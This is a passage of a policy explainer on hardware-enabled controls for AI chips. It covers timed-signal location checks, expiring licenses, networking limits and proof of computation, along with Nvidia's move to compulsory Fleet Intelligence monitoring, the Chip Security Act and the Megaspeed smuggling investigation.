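| Networking limits | Exchange data quickly only with a fixed group of chips | Makes smuggled chips worse for large training runs | Little, because most chatbots need few chips |
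| Proof of computation | Sign records of what it ran | None by itself | Could show which model and guardrail were running |

### Reporting a location

Satellite navigation is poorly suited to this job. GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data center, and smugglers can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main alternative is to time a signal:

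1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key, which proves its identity, and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

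Suppose a data center in southern Malaysia has bought Nvidia chips, and a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from one of them after 3 milliseconds. If the signal travelled through fiber-optic cable, the chip must be within 300 km of the landmark. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 km per millisecond through air, so a cautious inspector would raise the limit to 450 km, which still rules out China.

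The chip's owner can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the owner would have to copy the chip's secret key to a device near the landmark, so the method depends on the owner being unable to extract the key.

Ordinary delays also make the estimate less precise. Cables don't run in straight lines, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, the landmark can only place a chip in the next room to within 200 km. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time. The precision needed depends on how far the landmark is from the border in question. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border,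 so a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply arrived within 1.4 milliseconds.

Estimates of the cost of verifying chips' locations differ. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 think tank paper, proposed a software-only system that would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen call the cost feasible but "non-trivial". After comparing timed signals with inventory software and with inspections by mail, video and in person, they favor timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads.

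Those inspections matter because a chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't respond, and its owner may have smuggled it or may just be waiting for a spare part. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed to respond for innocent reasons, inspectors would have 1,000 cases to investigate. CSET expects the system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks its shortcomings have received too little attention.

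A chip's location also doesn't show how it is being used. A chip in Malaysia can serve a Chinese company over the internet, which is why the November 2026 export rule addresses remote customers. And if the furniture retailer and a fraudster kept their servers in the same building, a location check would give the same result for both.

### A license that expires

A chip could instead check for a license signed by an authorized issuer, and slow down or stop when the license ran out. The owner could install a new license from a memory stick, so the control would work even on a chip that never connects to the internet.

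Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the system would verify the license before a chip could connect.

A lawmaker would have to choose how long each license lasts. With 30-day licenses, a fraudster's chips would keep running for an average of 15 days after the issuer decided not to renew. One-day licenses would stop them sooner, but a day-long outage at the issuer could then stop nearly every chip. With 30-day licenses and evenly spread renewal dates, the same outage would stop about one chip in 30, or none if owners renewed a few days early.

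Licensing is the only one of the four proposals that could directly stop a harmful model on a privately owned server. But the chip wouldn't detect that the model was harmful, so the license issuer would need other evidence, such as a court judgment. Licensing also wouldn't apply to a fraudster who runs a small model on a gaming card, unless lawmakers extended it to ordinary computers.

### Limits on networking

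A 2024 RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues describes a "fixed set" of chips that exchange data at full speed with one another but only slowly with anything outside the set. The aim is to let companies use AI chips in small groups while making it hard to combine thousands of them for a large training run.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, and the groups exchange a two-byte correction for each parameter after every training step. Sending those 200 gigabytes takes 4 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second, but 27 minutes if the limit is 0.125 gigabytes per second, and training requires many thousands of steps. A 500-token chatbot answer is only about 2 kilobytes, so the slow link could still carry about 60,000 answers a second.

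The limit would therefore barely affect a deployed chatbot, unless the model was too big for one group of chips. It may not slow training for long either. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a training method called DiLoCo in which groups of chips exchanged results 500 times less often. If that worked equally well here, the average delay would fall from 27 minutes to about 3 seconds per step.

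### Proving what a chip computed

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of a model's weights during training. The developer would later show its training records to an inspector, who would repeat a sample of the steps and compare the results with the fingerprints. If the developer had falsified 1% of the steps, an inspector who repeated 300 random steps would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. This is the most intrusive of the four proposals because the inspector needs access to the developer's data and methods, or a trusted machine that can check them confidentially.

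A similar record could cover a model in use. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its hardware and software. That statement could be extended to cover the weights and guardrail behind each answer. The retailer could then check whether a host was running the weights Meta published, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin had to infer from patterns in the answers.

This proposal affects downstream safety most directly, but it works only if someone demands the proof, as a hospital might. It wouldn't protect a fraudster's victims, because they won't ask for the proof.

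### Nvidia's move from optional to compulsory monitoring

Nvidia argued publicly against built-in controls in August 2025, shortly after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote on the company's blog that a kill switch would be a "gift to hackers" because a single flaw could disable many machines. Nvidia's chips are also in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. Reber compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

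Reber cited the example of the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and it damaged users' trust. Reber accepted monitoring and diagnostic software as long as the customer knew about and agreed to it.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, announced that December, fitted this distinction because customers could leave it off. That has begun to change. In early November 2026, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a report that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The company also created a team for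 national security and global intelligence.

The tool uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is probably less than a tenth of the chips Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025 alone. Nvidia hasn't given a start date for the requirement.

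Nvidia briefly changed its chief executive between these two steps. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12 after revelations about his private life, including a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties then called for tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive, then reinstated Huang 11 days later. The leadership change probably doesn't explain the new policy, since the reported condition for Southeast Asian clouds came before Huang resigned and the company announced the wider requirement after he returned.

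Nvidia has shown no sign of accepting a hardwired off switch, but it has accepted compulsory software monitoring for some customers as a condition of doing business with it. A neocloud can refuse, but it would risk its supply of Nvidia chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require this kind of monitoring. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms before export and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

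The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism, whether hardware, firmware, software or physical inspection, that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted an exported chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, which could give a smuggler time to move incriminating items before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. Inspectors would need to come at random or on very short notice.

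The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that of course they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this. But Nvidia's November 30 announcement supports his account, since the company now plans to do much of what its trade group doubted was feasible. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports that engineers have already demonstrated timed location checks on H100s.

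Supporters also reject the comparison with a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backs the bill, claims in its reply to critics, *The Chip Security Act*, that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as *requiring* a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism, which would disable a chip outside an approved area. A vendor could apparently still build one voluntarily, and a later law such as Foster's could require something similar.

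In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other export measures to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

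On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed the measures. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, he was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. As of December 4, the leaders hadn't released the final text. The package still needed votes in both houses and President Trump's signature, so the Chip Security Act wasn't yet law. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but a last-minute change is possible. In 2025, with White House support, Nvidia successfully lobbied to have a similar export measure removed.

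The committee's version covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not affect chips that stay in the United States, where most AI compute is. Like the export rules, it also does not address the models that chips run.

### Megaspeed and the trouble with self-policing

Lawmakers' distrust of chip sellers owes a lot to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia chips. American officials suspect that it diverted some of them to China. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a chronology on November 16:

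- **2024:** The Commerce Department notices suspicious activity and opens an investigation.
- **May 2025:** Its investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American and Singaporean officials inspect the company's site and interview its chief executive.
- **Afterwards:** The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation.

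Nvidia thus stopped selling to Megaspeed only after the government had asked for its records, months after officials first became suspicious. The company may have had concerns earlier, but nothing in the chronology suggests that its own checks uncovered the problem.

The New York Times reported on November 9 that the Commerce Department had suddenly halted its Megaspeed inquiry. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the newspaper's explanation in its headline. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department. Both accounts could be true if the lawyer's intervention led to the request. The two departments say some public reporting was inaccurate but don't specify which parts. As of November 11, no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported.

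The case illustrates a conflict of interest, though it doesn't prove that Nvidia did anything wrong. Nvidia earns money from every sale and also decides how closely to check the buyer. Huang acknowledged to senators in December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, and the Justice Department has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration.

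Fleet Intelligence doesn't remove the conflict, because Nvidia runs it. CSET recommends that an independent body certified by BIS, the export control office, operate the landmarks and the servers that collect reports. It also recommends that a single organization track where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. With such a system, officials could have checked whether Megaspeed's chips were responding from the right country without relying on Nvidia's records.

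### Security, abuse, sales and delay

Reber's security argument is much stronger against licenses than against location checks. A location check uses a timed signal, which can't switch anything off and, unlike the Clipper Chip, doesn't expose the data a chip processes. It also builds on advanced chips' existing ability to prove their identity. A license system would create a new way for machines to fail, and hackers could attack the license issuer instead of thousands of separate data centers. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by exempting medical and transport equipment and giving owners time to fix a failed renewal.

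Owners could also tamper with the controls, and they would have years to try. A weakness that owners could exploit through software on every chip would be far more serious than one that required laboratory work on each chip. Seals and surprise inspections would help, but regulators should assume that a well-funded government could defeat the controls on at least some chips.

Governments could abuse licenses too. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a sweeping ban on dealing with Anthropic, the cloud providers followed a narrower version. An official who controlled licenses could have threatened the data centers that host Claude without the cloud providers' cooperation. One safeguard would be to renew every license automatically unless a judge ordered otherwise. Another would be to split the power to refuse among several organizations. Both would slow the response to a real emergency,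 and neither would reassure a foreign customer who doesn't trust American courts.

That distrust could cost American companies sales. A hospital in Germany or a ministry in Brazil may not want a machine that Washington can track, let alone one it can disable. The loss in China would be small for now, because Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue there, although it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips last quarter. Customers elsewhere have few alternatives while Huawei makes so few chips. Location checks might even increase sales if officials became more willing to approve exports that they could verify afterwards.

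Controls that need new hardware would also take years to matter. The software-only location checks that IAPS proposed could work on chips already in use, but reliable licenses and networking limits would probably need new designs. If every chip sold from the start of 2029 had a license check and the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, chips without the check would make up only 30% of capacity after one year and 9% after two, even if none were retired. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, they would still make up 44% after two years.

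The old stock of chips would soon be too small to matter to a developer that needs huge numbers of the newest ones. But a fraudster's eight H100s would keep working, and would probably run better open-weight models each year.
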